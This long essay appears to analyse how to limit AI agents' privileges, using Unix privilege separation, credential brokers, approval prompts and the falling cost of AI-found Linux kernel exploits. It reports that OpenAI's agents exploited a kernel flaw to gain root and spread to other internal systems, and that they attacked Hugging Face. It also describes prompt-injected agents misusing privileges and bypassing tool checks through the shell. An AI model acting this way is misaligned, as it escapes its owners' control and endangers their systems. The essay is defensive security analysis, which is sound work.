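One approach is to make the agent commit to a plan. In CaMeL and a similar system called FIDES, the model first writes a short program for the whole task. Software can then analyse the program's steps and how data moves between them. CaMeL runs the program through an interpreter that enforces the policy. For Ana's comparison, the program would read both files, compare them and save the result. Text in the report could distort the comparison, but it couldn't add a step that reads `notes`, because the program would already be written.

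These protections make an agent less flexible. A fixed plan suits Ana's comparison, but not a request to read a set of instructions and carry them out, because the necessary steps depend on what the agent reads. CaMeL and FIDES also need tools with a clear meaning, such as "send message". An agent that controls a browser through clicks and keystrokes has no such tools, and a rule about clicks would make little sense. Another system, ceLLMate, therefore checks the browser's messages to websites, which show more clearly what an action will do. Website developers have to supply information about those messages.

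MiniScope applies least privilege to online accounts. Many services use OAuth, a standard that limits a program's token to particular scopes, such as reading or managing a calendar. Some scopes contain others. For example, permission to manage a calendar normally includes permission to read it. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), MiniScope uses these relations to rank scopes. When the ranking leaves more than one option, MiniScope uses a model that assigns penalties to permissions and looks for the combination with the lowest total.

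A single smallest set of permissions may not exist. If the date of a meeting appears in both Ana's email and her calendar, an agent could find it with permission to read either one. Neither permission contains the other, and an agent given only one of them can't do without it, so both choices are minimal. Choosing between them requires deciding whether Ana's email is more private than her calendar. Whoever designs a cost model makes that decision in advance, and Ana might disagree.

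Progent also tries to enforce least privilege by controlling an agent's use of tools while the agent runs. Such systems can guarantee that the agent follows a given set of rules, but they don't protect against harmful actions that the rules allow.

Some newer designs try to set the limits before an attacker can influence them. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) presents CapScope, which controls a coding agent's tools for reading, writing, editing and running commands. CapScope predicts what a task will need before the agent sees any repository text or tool output. Ordinary software turns this prediction into an upper limit for the whole task, and sub-agents can receive only authority within that limit. A misleading comment in the code therefore can't raise the limit. However, if the prediction leaves out something the task needs, the agent has to do without it or someone has to intervene.

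AgenTRIM first checks what an agent's tools do, then narrows the set available at each step. PAuth splits a request into parts and derives permissions for each. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that such a split can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt could lead to requests for broader access than the user intended.

*AgenticOS* requires a policy before an agent can start. The agent must submit a manifest, a structured list of the inputs, outputs, websites and tools it will need, and the system then creates only the matching capabilities. An agent that has not declared network access has no function for reaching the network. But Zhao and colleagues assume in their security analysis that the manifest comes from a trusted source, and their design would enforce a careless manifest as strictly as a good one.

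A fair test of these systems has to count what they prevent the owner from doing, because software that refuses every request would stop every attack. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends measuring wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks, and notes that researchers have not agreed on criteria. Without these measurements, a low rate of successful attacks could result from either a precise policy or an agent that can no longer do much.

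Evidence suggests that agents can't be relied on to limit their own privileges, though leaving the choice to them would be easier. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios where a tool with fewer privileges would have been enough. Six of the agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases. They did not necessarily misuse the extra power, but anyone who misled them could have used it.

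### Asking the owner

The remaining option is to ask the owner as the need arises. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, recommends that agents start with minimal access and request more when they need it. The owner then decides a small part of the policy with each approval prompt they answer. This assumes that the owner understands what they are granting and has time to think about it.

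The number of prompts can make this unrealistic. An agent that asked for permission twice a minute would make 960 requests in an eight-hour day. If Ana spent five seconds on each, she would need 80 minutes, and five seconds is hardly enough to understand an unfamiliar shell command. People then begin to approve requests without considering them. Pirch and colleagues expect this approval fatigue, already familiar from phones, to occur with agents too.

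Fewer prompts create a different risk, because whoever decides which actions need approval may exempt a dangerous one. Claude Code required approval for many commands that could send data to unknown destinations, but mistakenly exempted one of them. The leak of secrets from a developer's machine, mentioned earlier, went through that command, so the developer had no prompt to refuse.

Prompts can also fail when they do appear. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that a user might not understand a request and let a malicious program proceed. Human error or misunderstanding contributed to two of the eleven attacks on agents that it analyzes. These cases and the warning from Pirch and colleagues make approval fatigue plausible, but they don't measure how often people approve agent requests they should refuse.

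Prompts probably work best when they are rare and describe an action in terms the owner knows. Ana can judge whether to send `draft` to Ben, but she is much less able to judge a long shell command, and she may not know that something in a stranger's email led the agent to request it. Zhao and colleagues would reserve human confirmation for serious steps such as sending an email or transferring money. Their analysis also treats these approvals as trusted, so it offers little protection if Ana has stopped reading the prompts.

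Watson and colleagues mention a way to grant access without asking the user a separate question. In a "powerbox", the user picks a file in an ordinary-looking dialogue window that runs with the user's full authority, and the program receives a capability for that file alone. Dragging a file into a program's window can have the same effect. Ana would have to show the agent which draft she meant anyway, and doing so would also give it permission. This comes close to Saltzer and Schroeder's ideal that protection should match the user's picture of what needs protecting.

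It works well for a task like the comparison, where Ana knows at the start which two files the agent needs. It does not help much if she wants the agent to search several years of documents for everything relevant to a tax return. She would then have to hand over a whole directory, and a misled agent could use every file in it.

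## Set-user-ID programs and privilege separation

Ordinary users sometimes need to do things that only root may do, such as changing an entry in the password file. Unix allows this through programs that run with more privilege than the user who starts them. A mistake in any of these programs can give an attacker control of the whole machine. Privilege separation reduces that danger by splitting a program so that only a small part has high privilege and the rest must send it requests for privileged operations. Its designers assumed that an attacker might take over the larger part completely, so privilege separation is a better starting point for AI agents than file permissions.

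### Changing a password without being root

Unix keeps every user's scrambled password in a file that only root can change. Ana must be able to change her own entry but not Ben's. Permission bits can't enforce this because they apply to a whole file.

The solution is a program called `passwd`, which belongs to root and has its set-user-ID bit turned on. Every process has a real user ID, which records who started it, and an effective user ID, which the kernel uses in permission checks. The two are normally the same. But when Ana runs `passwd`, the bit makes the kernel set the effective user ID to 0, the ID of the program's owner, and leave the real user ID as hers. The process can now write to the password file. It uses the real user ID to determine whose entry to change, asks for Ana's current password and replaces that entry.

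The kernel does not enforce the last step. A process with effective user ID 0 can change any entry, or any other file, so only the code of `passwd` stops Ana from changing Ben's password. That code is therefore part of the trusted computing base, as is every other set-user-ID program owned by root. Ana also controls much of what such a program works with, including its arguments and input. If she finds a bug that these can trigger, she may be able to gain root or kernel privilege from an ordinary account on the same machine, which is called local privilege escalation.

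Administrators can grant root's powers more selectively with `sudo`, which runs a command as root or another user if a rules file permits it. A rule might let Ben restart the printing service and do nothing else as root. But `sudo` is itself a set-user-ID program, and for almost ten years it had a flaw, disclosed in 2021, that let local users become root.

Large privileged programs were worse. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein began writing the mail server qmail in 1995 because he was tired of the security holes in Sendmail, then the most popular mail server. Bernstein (2007) recalled in *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0* that Sendmail's design made any minor bug in 41,000 lines of code a major security risk. He counted fourteen Sendmail holes that became public in 1996 and 1997, and did not count later ones.

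An agent that runs under Ana's account can start all the set-user-ID programs that she can. By default, `sudo` asks for the user's own password, which is some evidence that the user is present, but many administrators waive the password requirement for convenience. An agent can then run the exempted commands as root. A simple remedy on Linux is a setting that makes the kernel ignore set-user-ID bits for a process and everything it starts.

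### Two processes for one login

In *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (2003), Provos, Friedl and Honeyman described how they split OpenSSH, the program many Unix machines use for remote logins. Its server has to read messages from strangers on the internet. It also needs root's privileges to check passwords, use the machine's private key and start a session under the right account. In the original design, one process did both jobs, so a bug in the code that read network messages could give a stranger root's privileges.

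In the new design, each connection gets two processes. The monitor keeps root's privileges and never reads from the network. The other process, its child, handles all the network traffic but has an otherwise unused user ID, and an empty directory is the only part of the file system it can reach. It has to ask the monitor for anything that needs privilege. A login with a password goes roughly like this:

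1. The child asks for some numbers it needs to set up encryption, which are in a file it can't open.
2. It asks the monitor to sign a message that proves the machine's identity. The monitor returns the signature and keeps the private key.
3. It passes on the user name, and the monitor replies whether that account may log in.
4. It passes on the password, and the monitor replies whether it is correct.
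5. The child hands over the state of the connection and exits. The monitor starts a new child with the user's own ID, which continues the session.

The monitor has a fixed table of requests and tracks how far the login has progressed. At the start it accepts only the first two requests, each only once. Next it accepts only a user name, and after that only authentication attempts. If a request is invalid or comes at the wrong time, the monitor shuts down and the connection ends.

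An ordinary sandbox could not do this job as well. The monitor checks the password itself, so it has a record of whether the user has logged in. A sandbox has no such record, so it would have to permit everything a logged-in user might need, even when a stranger controlled the process.

The split required changes to about 950 of OpenSSH's 44,000 lines and about 3,000 new ones, and it made no noticeable difference to speed. Of the code that Provos and colleagues counted, including outside libraries, 67.7% now ran without special privilege, as did 75% of OpenSSH's own code. If bugs are spread evenly, about two thirds of them can no longer give an attacker extra privilege. Bugs are rarely spread evenly, so this estimate is rough, but the record of real flaws supports it. Provos and colleagues examined five known flaws that had allowed an attacker to become root, three of them without logging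 in, and they found that the new design would have contained all five. One was in an outside compression library, so inspecting OpenSSH's own code could not have revealed it. Some of the five were discovered only after Provos and colleagues had built the new design.

### What may fall and what must hold

Provos and colleagues assumed that an attacker could gain complete control of the child and make any system call from it. Their design depended on the monitor, including the code that reads the child's requests, and the kernel being secure. They admitted in a footnote that the assumption about the kernel is sometimes false, since a bug in an OpenBSD system call had let an attacker run code inside the kernel. They also left out attacks that only exhaust the machine's resources, and their design could not stop the child from making network connections.

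File permissions protect Ana from Ben but trust every program she runs. Privilege separation treats the child process as untrusted, even though it is part of the same program and came from the same developers, so the design already allows for a hostile insider. The protection holds whether the child misbehaves because of a bug, a bribe or a misleading email, and however quickly it sends requests, as long as the monitor checks each one correctly. The design still assumes that flaws are hard to find, but that assumption now covers less code. The monitor itself had about 900 lines, and the privileged side as a whole had about 8,400.

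Browsers use the same idea. Chromium handles web pages in processes with little access, which must go through a more privileged process for tasks such as opening a file. qmail also divided its work among separate processes, several of which ran under their own accounts. In 1997 Bernstein offered $500 to the first person to publish a security hole in qmail, and ten years later he reported that nobody had found one.

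However, Bernstein attributed this record to qmail having very few bugs rather than to its separate accounts. He wrote that minimising privilege "didn't help at all". An attacker who took over the account for outgoing mail could not have become root, but could still have stolen or altered everyone's outgoing mail. Bernstein considered code untrusted only if nothing it did could violate the user's security requirements, and by that standard almost all of qmail was still trusted.

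OpenSSH comes much closer to meeting this standard. Before login, the child serves only one connection, so an attacker who takes it over gains little beyond control of their own connection. After login, the child has only the rights of the authenticated user. Bernstein's example of a program that would fully meet the standard converts a single compressed image and has no other access to the machine. Whoever made the image can take over the converter, but controls only the resulting picture, which they controlled anyway.

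Bernstein warned that the protection "becomes meaningless as soon as one program handles data from more than one source", because the operating system can't protect one email from another inside the same mail program. His objection matters even more for agents, because most people want an agent to combine sources. A model that reads one stranger's email and returns only a date from it would pass Bernstein's test, but a model that reads the whole inbox and can send replies would fail it.

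### Keeping keys away from the model

A designer can apply privilege separation to an agent by treating the model and any code it writes as the child. A separate process then holds the credentials (passwords and access tokens) and checks each request against a policy. The model must not be able to modify that process or its policy. An attacker must find a bug to take control of OpenSSH's child, but a sentence in a document may be enough to take control of a model. The privileged part of an agent will therefore receive hostile requests far more often than OpenSSH's does.

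Many agents have no such division, including the four runtimes that Pirch and colleagues tested. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) compared coding agents with 116 mechanisms from operating system textbooks. It judged that 11 had a real equivalent in agents and 65, including privilege separation, were missing. Its tests of Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI found that the checks were in individual tools and did not cover the whole process. If the file tool refused to write to a file, the agent could still write to it through the shell. Sub-agents also inherited their parents' permissions.

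Most of these verdicts come from analysis of documentation and design. The tests covered 25 of the 116 mechanisms, with one model and no person at the keyboard, and did not measure how often attacks succeed. Even without success rates, the shell result shows that the check does not apply to every route, so it fails Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor run on every reference.

Credentials are often just as exposed. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol. It found that 88% of the servers need credentials, 53% rely on fixed keys or personal tokens, and only 8.5% use OAuth's more limited tokens. The paper also cites a survey that found 24,008 secrets in the protocol's configuration files on public GitHub pages; 2,117 of the secrets were valid. A misled agent could leak any of these keys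 it can read.

Several companies now keep credentials outside the environment where an agent's code runs. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that its hosted agent service first ran everything in one container, an isolated environment with its own view of the machine. Code that Claude wrote ran in the same container as the credentials, so an attacker could get them just by misleading Claude into looking around the container. Anthropic moved the runtime out of the container and put tokens for outside services in a vault. When Claude calls a tool, a proxy fetches the token from the vault and contacts the service, so neither the runtime nor the container ever has the token.

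Anthropic considered giving the agent narrower tokens, but decided that this relies on a guess about what Claude can't do with a limited token, and that the guess gets worse as models improve. This is a good reason to remove the token from the agent, but it doesn't justify keeping the token broad, because the proxy still acts with whatever rights the token carries.

GitHub's agents for software projects come closest to OpenSSH's design. According to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), the agent runs in a container without secrets. One proxy adds the key for the model service to the agent's requests, and a separate gateway holds the credentials for tools. The agent can read the project but can only propose changes, such as a comment or a new issue, by writing them to a buffer. After the agent stops, other software checks that the owner allowed this kind of change, that the number of changes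 is within a limit (for example, three proposed code changes per run), and that the text contains no secrets or unwanted links. A separate job with write permission then makes the changes that pass.

OpenSSH's child process has only an empty directory, while GitHub's agent can see much of the machine's file system but mostly can't change it. Programming requires compilers and many other tools, and GitHub describes giving the agent this access as a trade-off between security and usefulness.

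The trusted part is also much larger than OpenSSH's monitor. GitHub's *Security Architecture* lists the hardware, the kernel, the software that runs containers, and three privileged containers, and says that the other guarantees may not hold if this layer fails. Any program in the agent's container may be able to use the model service through the proxy, even though it can't take the key.

Agents can also take over a trusted component, as OpenAI's agents did with their package service before the attack on Hugging Face. A credential gateway is an even more attractive target because it may hold many users' keys, so it should do as little as possible, as Saltzer and Schroeder advised for any protection mechanism.

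Other designs follow the same pattern:

- Nvidia's OpenShell adds the key for the model service in a router outside the sandbox.
- Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, present a prototype in which a local broker contacts a website or logs in to another machine for the agent. The agent gets permission for a particular action but never sees the key.
- Hartman (2026), in *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)*, proposes a common specification, in which agents receive only short-lived substitutes for the real credentials. One part of the broker decides whether to grant a request and another delivers the credential.

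The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, agrees. Its *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) recommends fixed controls outside the agent's reasoning, which nobody can override by manipulating what the model reads. A 2026 standard from the security organisation OWASP, cited in *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (2026), similarly requires ordinary software or a policy engine, never the model, to enforce access decisions.

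### How well a separate gate works

Anthropic's and GitHub's accounts explain why their designs should work but don't report how often attacks still succeed. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) does measure this, for a research design with four roles: a planner proposes an action, a policy gate judges it, an executor carries it out and an auditor keeps the record. The planner must describe the action in a fixed format, so the gate doesn't have to interpret a shell command, which is easy to get wrong. Each approval works once and only for the exact bytes the gate approved, so the agent can't get approval for one command and then run another.

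On a benchmark of 313 cases, attacks succeeded 98.3% of the time when actions ran directly and 7.7% of the time when they went through the gate. When Jing reran 66 of the attacks on the real implementation, the overall rate was 7.6%, but many individual cases came out differently. The overall rate is therefore more reliable than any list of which attacks work.

The gate also refused 11.1% of legitimate requests. At that rate, an agent that made 200 such requests in a day would meet about 22 wrongful refusals, and its owner would have to deal with them or loosen the policy. OpenSSH's monitor has no comparable problem because it can check a password against a stored value, whereas the gate has no stored value that determines whether an action is acceptable.

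A second model could make this judgement, and GitHub's system includes one as an additional check. It examines the buffered changes for leaked secrets or malicious code and can stop them, but has no write permission. Li and colleagues point out that such monitors are weak because they read text that the agent controls. Christodorescu and colleagues add that a model in this position becomes part of the trusted computing base, even though its behaviour is probabilistic. They think it may be impossible to build provable defences on such a base. A second model is still useful behind fixed checks, since its mistakes can let through only what those checks already allow.

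### When the permitted request is the harmful one

Privilege separation prevents the exposed part of a program from gaining extra rights but doesn't control how it uses the rights it has. After a successful login, for example, OpenSSH's monitor doesn't check why the user wants to delete a file. Similarly, a broker for Ana's email would keep her password secret but still send `draft` to a stranger if a misled agent requested it.

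Agents seem to be poor at refusing such requests by themselves. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested agents on 50 cases in which an attacker tried to misuse privileges the agent already held. The attacks succeeded 90.55% of the time against agents that choose each step after seeing the previous result, and 79.05% against agents that plan first. A vault for the keys would not have prevented these actions if its policy allowed them. These rates are averages across the models tested and may be lower for newer ones, as Pirch and colleagues' results with GPT-5.5 suggest.

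GitHub's limits on the number and content of changes reduce this kind of damage. They would stop an agent from flooding a project with hundreds of issues, but a single plausible, harmful change could still pass. The Frontier Model Forum describes a stricter rule, under which an agent may never combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with outsiders. Under this rule, Ana's agent could compare `draft` with the stranger's report, but she would have to send the result to Ben herself. That takes little effort for one comparison, but the rule would severely limit an assistant whose main job is to answer her email.

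Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, describe a system that allows an action only if every principal that influenced it has permission to take it, much as Mao and colleagues proposed for Trojan horses. If the stranger's report influenced the request to send `draft`, the system checks the stranger's permissions as well as Ana's and refuses, because the stranger has no right to that file. *Conflux* proves that no action can exceed the permissions of any principal recorded as influencing it, provided that, among other conditions, every action passes through the check and permissions are up to date.

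The proof also requires an accurate record of every input that influenced the model, which is difficult to obtain. Christodorescu and colleagues compare the problem with web pages, which also load instructions from many places. A browser usually knows which address a script came from and can restrict it on that basis, but it is hard to establish where an instruction inside an agent came from. A cautious system could count everything the agent has read as an influence. Like Mao and colleagues' tracking, it would then block legitimate work, such as sending Ben the comparison, unless Ana consented separately.

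## The shared kernel and the cost of finding a flaw in it

The kernel enforces all the protections in the previous sections, so a single flaw in it can defeat them all at once. Administrators have long run machines whose kernels probably contained such flaws, and the risk was acceptable while few people had the skill to find and use one. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents found 948 flaws in Linux that each let an ordinary account become root, at an average cost of about $1,280.

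### One kernel behind every account

Suppose Ana runs her agent under the separate account `ana-agent` and keeps her passwords in a process the agent can't access. The kernel records in its own memory which account each process belongs to. All the code in the Linux kernel shares that memory and runs with full hardware privilege, so a bug in an obscure device driver can be as damaging as one in the permission check. If the agent exploits such a bug to become root, the kernel's later checks work as designed and let it do anything. It can then read Ana's notes and passwords, and the files of Ben, who has never used an agent.

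Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release as AI bug hunters* gives the kernel's size as 40 million lines of code. Anderson thought GCOS III, which had at most 300,000 instructions, was far too large to verify. Lines and instructions are different units, but Linux is clearly much larger. No machine uses all of this code, since much of it supports particular hardware, but the part any one machine uses is still far too large to check completely.

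### Why administrators could wait

A local privilege escalation is useless to someone who can't run programs on the machine. On a shared university or company computer, the people who could run programs were students, colleagues or customers, and the administrator knew who they were. An outsider first had to gain access, for example with a stolen password.

The attacker then had to find a flaw and exploit it. These are separate skills, because most bugs only crash a program, and using one to take control of the machine is much harder. *ExploitGym*, by Wang, Schiller and colleagues, describes this second step as difficult even for human security researchers after decades of work on it. Fixing a kernel flaw normally requires the administrator to restart the machine and interrupt everyone's work. Given that disruption and the difficulty of an attack, waiting for the next scheduled maintenance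 was often sensible.

An agent weakens both parts of this reasoning. Its owner gives it an account and expects it to run programs, so anyone who can mislead the agent is already past the first obstacle. A commenter in a Hacker News thread posted by ggallas said that a recent Linux flaw alone doesn't help an attacker, who must first gain access to the system, but that a prompt injection in an OpenClaw skill could now provide that access.

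The skill has also become easier to obtain. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability* describes how Heelan used o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, to find a previously unknown flaw in the kernel's file-sharing server. Heelan is a security researcher who was already examining that code, but the model had no tools or agent runtime.

### What a search costs

Saltzer and Schroeder's doubt about calculating a work factor for flaws still holds for any single search. But when somebody runs thousands of similar searches and records the bill, the average becomes measurable. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, then

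expected cost of one success = *c* / *p*

The formula adds the cost of the failed attempts to that of the successful one. Omitting them is an easy mistake that makes the figure far too low.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test from the spring in which Anthropic ran the model about a thousand times on OpenBSD, a Unix system known for its security. The model found a 27-year-old flaw that an attacker could have used to crash OpenBSD machines over the network. The successful run cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. The thousand runs together cost just under $20,000 and also produced several dozen other findings. The average finding therefore cost a few hundred dollars, but finding one as serious as the 27-year-old flaw cost nearly $20,000.

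Mythos Preview also obtained local privilege escalations on Linux without human help. Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked it one evening for a way to take over a program remotely and had a working attack the next morning. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, turned flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into a working attack only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced a working attack 181 times.

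Most of the flaws from those tests were still secret in April because developers had fixed fewer than 1% of them. Outside experts checked 198 of the reports by hand and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases, so most of the reports were not false alarms.

### ExploitGym

A month later, Wang and colleagues published a more systematic measurement of the second skill, using a flaw that somebody else has found. They are mainly university researchers, with colleagues at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI's agents were taking before they attacked Hugging Face, contains 898 real flaws:

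- 520 in ordinary programs, from 161 software projects
- 185 in V8, the part of Chromium-based browsers that runs JavaScript
- 193 in the Linux kernel

The agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It then has two hours to turn this into an attack that retrieves the hidden flag. A second AI agent reads the record of the attempt and rejects it if the first agent used a different, easier flaw.

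In the main results, the standard defences were off. The last column applies the formula above to Wang and colleagues' estimate of the average cost per task.

| Model | Tasks solved, of 898 | Kernel tasks solved, of 193 | Average cost per task | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 1 | $21.76 | about $1,300 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 1 | $25.43 | about $420 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 22 | $34.55 | about $260 |
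| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 12 | not given | not given |

GPT-5.5 cost more per attempt than GPT-5.4 but less per success, because it succeeded more than twice as often. The kernel was the hardest of the three areas. GPT-5.5 solved 11% of the kernel tasks and Mythos Preview solved 6%, compared with the roughly 20% that Mythos Preview solved in each of the other two areas.

Each task can also run with standard defences switched on. One kernel defence loads the kernel at an unpredictable place in memory each time the machine starts. Wang and colleagues found that the defences reduced success rates substantially, but not to zero. The models ran with their safeguards disabled, under special access programmes. When OpenAI's default safety filters were on, they blocked every attempt by GPT-5.5 under the normal instructions.

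These scores were soon out of date. By July, two months after the test was published, OpenAI's models had together solved 78% of the tasks, all but 198. That figure isn't directly comparable with GPT-5.5's 120, since it combines many models and attempts, and some of the solutions may have used shortcuts that the original rules would reject.

### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

ExploitGym gives the agent its flaw. In October OpenAI had agents do the whole job, starting from nothing but the kernel's code, and on November 4, 2026 it published the results in OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*. The model was GPT-6 Cyber, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026). Leong (2026), in *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux*, outlines the stages:

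1. Scout agents choose the parts of the kernel that most deserve attention.
2. Analyst agents read those parts and flag suspicious code.
3. Triage agents try to reproduce each suspected flaw in an isolated virtual machine.
4. Exploit agents test whether the flaw can give an ordinary user root despite the kernel's modern defences.
5. The system drafts a patch, which people then review.

The third stage confirmed 1,724 flaws, and the fourth produced working escalations for 948 of them, or 55%. Fikar reports in *OpenAI našlo 948 lokálních eskalací práv v linuxovém jádře* that the run also demonstrated 219 leaks of information from the kernel. The 55% success rate is the biggest change from the spring. In May, the best model completed 11% of ExploitGym's kernel tasks with the standard defences off. The two sets of flaws differ, and ExploitGym had a two-hour limit, but a gap this large would be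 hard to explain without a large improvement in the models.

The search took about 30 hours and used $1,213,430 of computing at OpenAI's prices for customers, as Amprazis (2026), in *Η AI εντόπισε 948 ευπάθειες στο Linux μέσα σε μόλις 30 ώρες*, reports. The cost per working escalation is a simple division:

$1,213,430 / 948 ≈ $1,280

*AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) gives the same figure. The cost is about $704 per flaw if all 1,724 confirmed flaws are counted. Many agents worked in parallel, so the run produced a working escalation every two minutes on average.

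### How that compares with human work

Companies pay rewards, called bug bounties, to people who report flaws. Amprazis values the bounties for the 948 flaws at $18.9 million to $66.3 million in total, or roughly $20,000 to $70,000 each. The agents' work cost between a sixteenth and a fifty-fifth of what the bounties would have paid.

A bounty, though, can be much higher than the cost of finding a flaw when flaws are scarce. No programme would keep paying $20,000 per flaw if someone delivered 948 in one week. Estimates of labour are a better guide to cost. Anderson's panel allowed one person up to a month to find a flaw in an unrepaired system, and at that rate 948 flaws would take one person up to 79 years. A month may be too short for Linux, because GCOS III was a smaller system with weaker defences. At $100 an hour, $1,280 would pay a specialist for less than two working days.

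OpenAI's *patch the planet* gives another labour estimate, from the security company Trail of Bits. The company's engineers used an earlier model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to build an automated bug-finding laboratory in less than a day, and they estimated that the same work by hand would ordinarily take at least several weeks. This is only a judgement by people who were working with OpenAI, but they do such work for a living.

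| Work | What the money bought | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Anderson's panel, 1972 | One flaw found and exploited by a person | under $3,000, or over $20,000 today |
| Carlini and colleagues, April 2026 | A thousand searches of OpenBSD, several dozen findings | under $20,000 in total |
| Wang and colleagues, May 2026 | One supplied flaw exploited by GPT-5.5, standard defences off | about $260 |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | One Linux flaw found and exploited, modern defences on | about $1,280 |
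| Bounties, from Amprazis | One flaw of the kind OpenAI found | about $20,000 to $70,000 |

The $1,280 covers the use of the model, but not the large expenses of training it and paying the people who designed the pipeline. Kovacs describes the model as unreleased, so a criminal could not have bought the same search in November. But OpenAI expects openly available models to reach comparable abilities soon, and anyone who runs such a model can remove its safeguards.

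An attacker who needs only one flaw might also pay more or less than the $1,280 average. The first flaw might cost more because the scouts have to survey the kernel before anyone finds anything. It might cost less because the attacker can stop there, whereas OpenAI kept going and paid to find harder flaws too.

Even so, the work factor has changed enough to affect ordinary machines. Someone with $10,000 could expect to buy seven or eight flaws at $1,280 each, but not even one at $20,000. An administrator who repairs the flaw an attacker is using gains little if the attacker can replace it for $1,280. A new flaw every month would cost about $15,000 a year, which is less than many companies lose in a day when their main system is down. A small criminal group could afford such attacks, and so could an ordinary customer whose agent has a large budget and a badly chosen goal.

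### A flaw that was already public

An attacker doesn't need to search for a flaw if someone else has already published one. On July 19, 2026, some of OpenAI's agents used a published flaw inside the company's own network. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company’s Own Systems*, they found that the kernel on their machine had a recently published flaw and that an attack for it was already public. They adapted the attack, became root on the machine that hosted their container and went on to other connected systems. OpenAI's investigation found that this incident was unrelated to the attack on Hugging Face.

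CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, later added the flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are known to have used, and recommended that organisations fix it by August 30, six weeks after the agents had used it. SecurityWeek knew of no other attack with this flaw, so an administrator who waited for news of human attackers before patching would have been too late to stop the agents.

One machine at one company is too little evidence to tell how long patches usually take, and OpenAI may have given its research machines low priority. But OpenAI has its own security staff and knew better than almost anyone what its models could do, so most smaller organisations probably don't patch faster.

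Much of the delay comes from the number of people involved. Kernel developers first accept a fix and publish it in a new release. Companies that distribute Linux then build and test their own versions, and each administrator has to install the update and restart the machine. The fix is public from the first step, and attackers can use it to find the flaw. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could turn flaws that were known but not yet widely patched into working attacks, so each day of delay is now more dangerous than when writing such attacks took an expert.

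Some people in the Linux community think that the release process is too slow. Brown (2026), in *Zack's Kernel News*, reports that Artem Tashkinov complained about it after a run of serious flaws, including one called Copy Fail. He argued that issuing whole new point releases (such as 7.0.4) does not work when several core parts of the kernel need urgent repairs.

How urgent a patch is depends on who else uses the kernel. The bug bounty company Bugcrowd advised patching Copy Fail as a top priority on machines where several customers share a kernel or where AI-written code runs in a sandbox, but considered an ordinary schedule enough for machines that serve a single customer. This is close to the old practice of trusting people on the same machine, except that agents are now treated as untrusted.

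### Whether the repairs can keep up

Another commenter in the same Hacker News thread saw little new in this, writing that local privilege escalations in Linux were "a dime a dozen" even before Mythos. That seems right. Saltzer circulated a list of unfixed holes in Multics in 1974, and CISA's list of flaws that attackers have used includes more than two dozen in the Linux kernel. But if such flaws were always plentiful, shared computers must have relied for protection on the skill needed to exploit them and on the other obstacles in an attacker's way. AI models have reduced the skill needed.

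*OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a third of the flaws in OpenAI's count were already under public discussion. Excluding those leaves about 632 and raises the cost per flaw to about $1,920, still less than a tenth of the lowest bounty value. The events of July 19 showed that the known flaws can also do harm, and flaws that people are discussing but have not fixed may cost the least to exploit.

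The strongest reason for optimism is that defenders can use the same tools. OpenAI's pipeline drafted a patch for each of the 948 flaws, and an accepted patch protects every machine that installs it. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more in the long run, though they warn that the transition may be tumultuous. They compare models with fuzzers, programs that feed software millions of random inputs to find ones that crash it. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they became an important part of defence.

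For now, human review limits how quickly patches can be accepted. Somebody who understands the code has to check each draft, since a bad patch can break machines or introduce another flaw. In Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026), the kernel developer Lorenzo Stoakes describes AI-generated changes growing from a weekly event to "half of what I see in review". He has stopped offering reviews outside the areas he maintains. Tom's Hardware quotes maintainers who are "completely overwhelmed". Attackers don't need human reviewers, because a computer can check whether an attack works.

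Administrators face a similar surge in patches. Microsoft fixed 206 flaws in June, 622 in July and 974 in September, and Oracle fixed 1,449 in a single month. Few organisations can test that many changes before installing them, so a patch may sit unused for weeks even when developers wrote it in a day.

OpenAI's report credits the kernel's maintainers with moving quickly. By November 6, two days after publication, they had fixed 61 of the 948 flaws, or 6%. That is impressive for volunteers and company developers with other work to do, though OpenAI had made its search in October. Fixes may now be arriving faster than new reports in BPF, a part of the kernel that runs small programs safely. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still directs its development, said in November that BPF's lead developer had told him so. Torvalds called this "lovely if true" and thought that most other areas had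 not reached that point.

### How to tell whether the stock of flaws is shrinking

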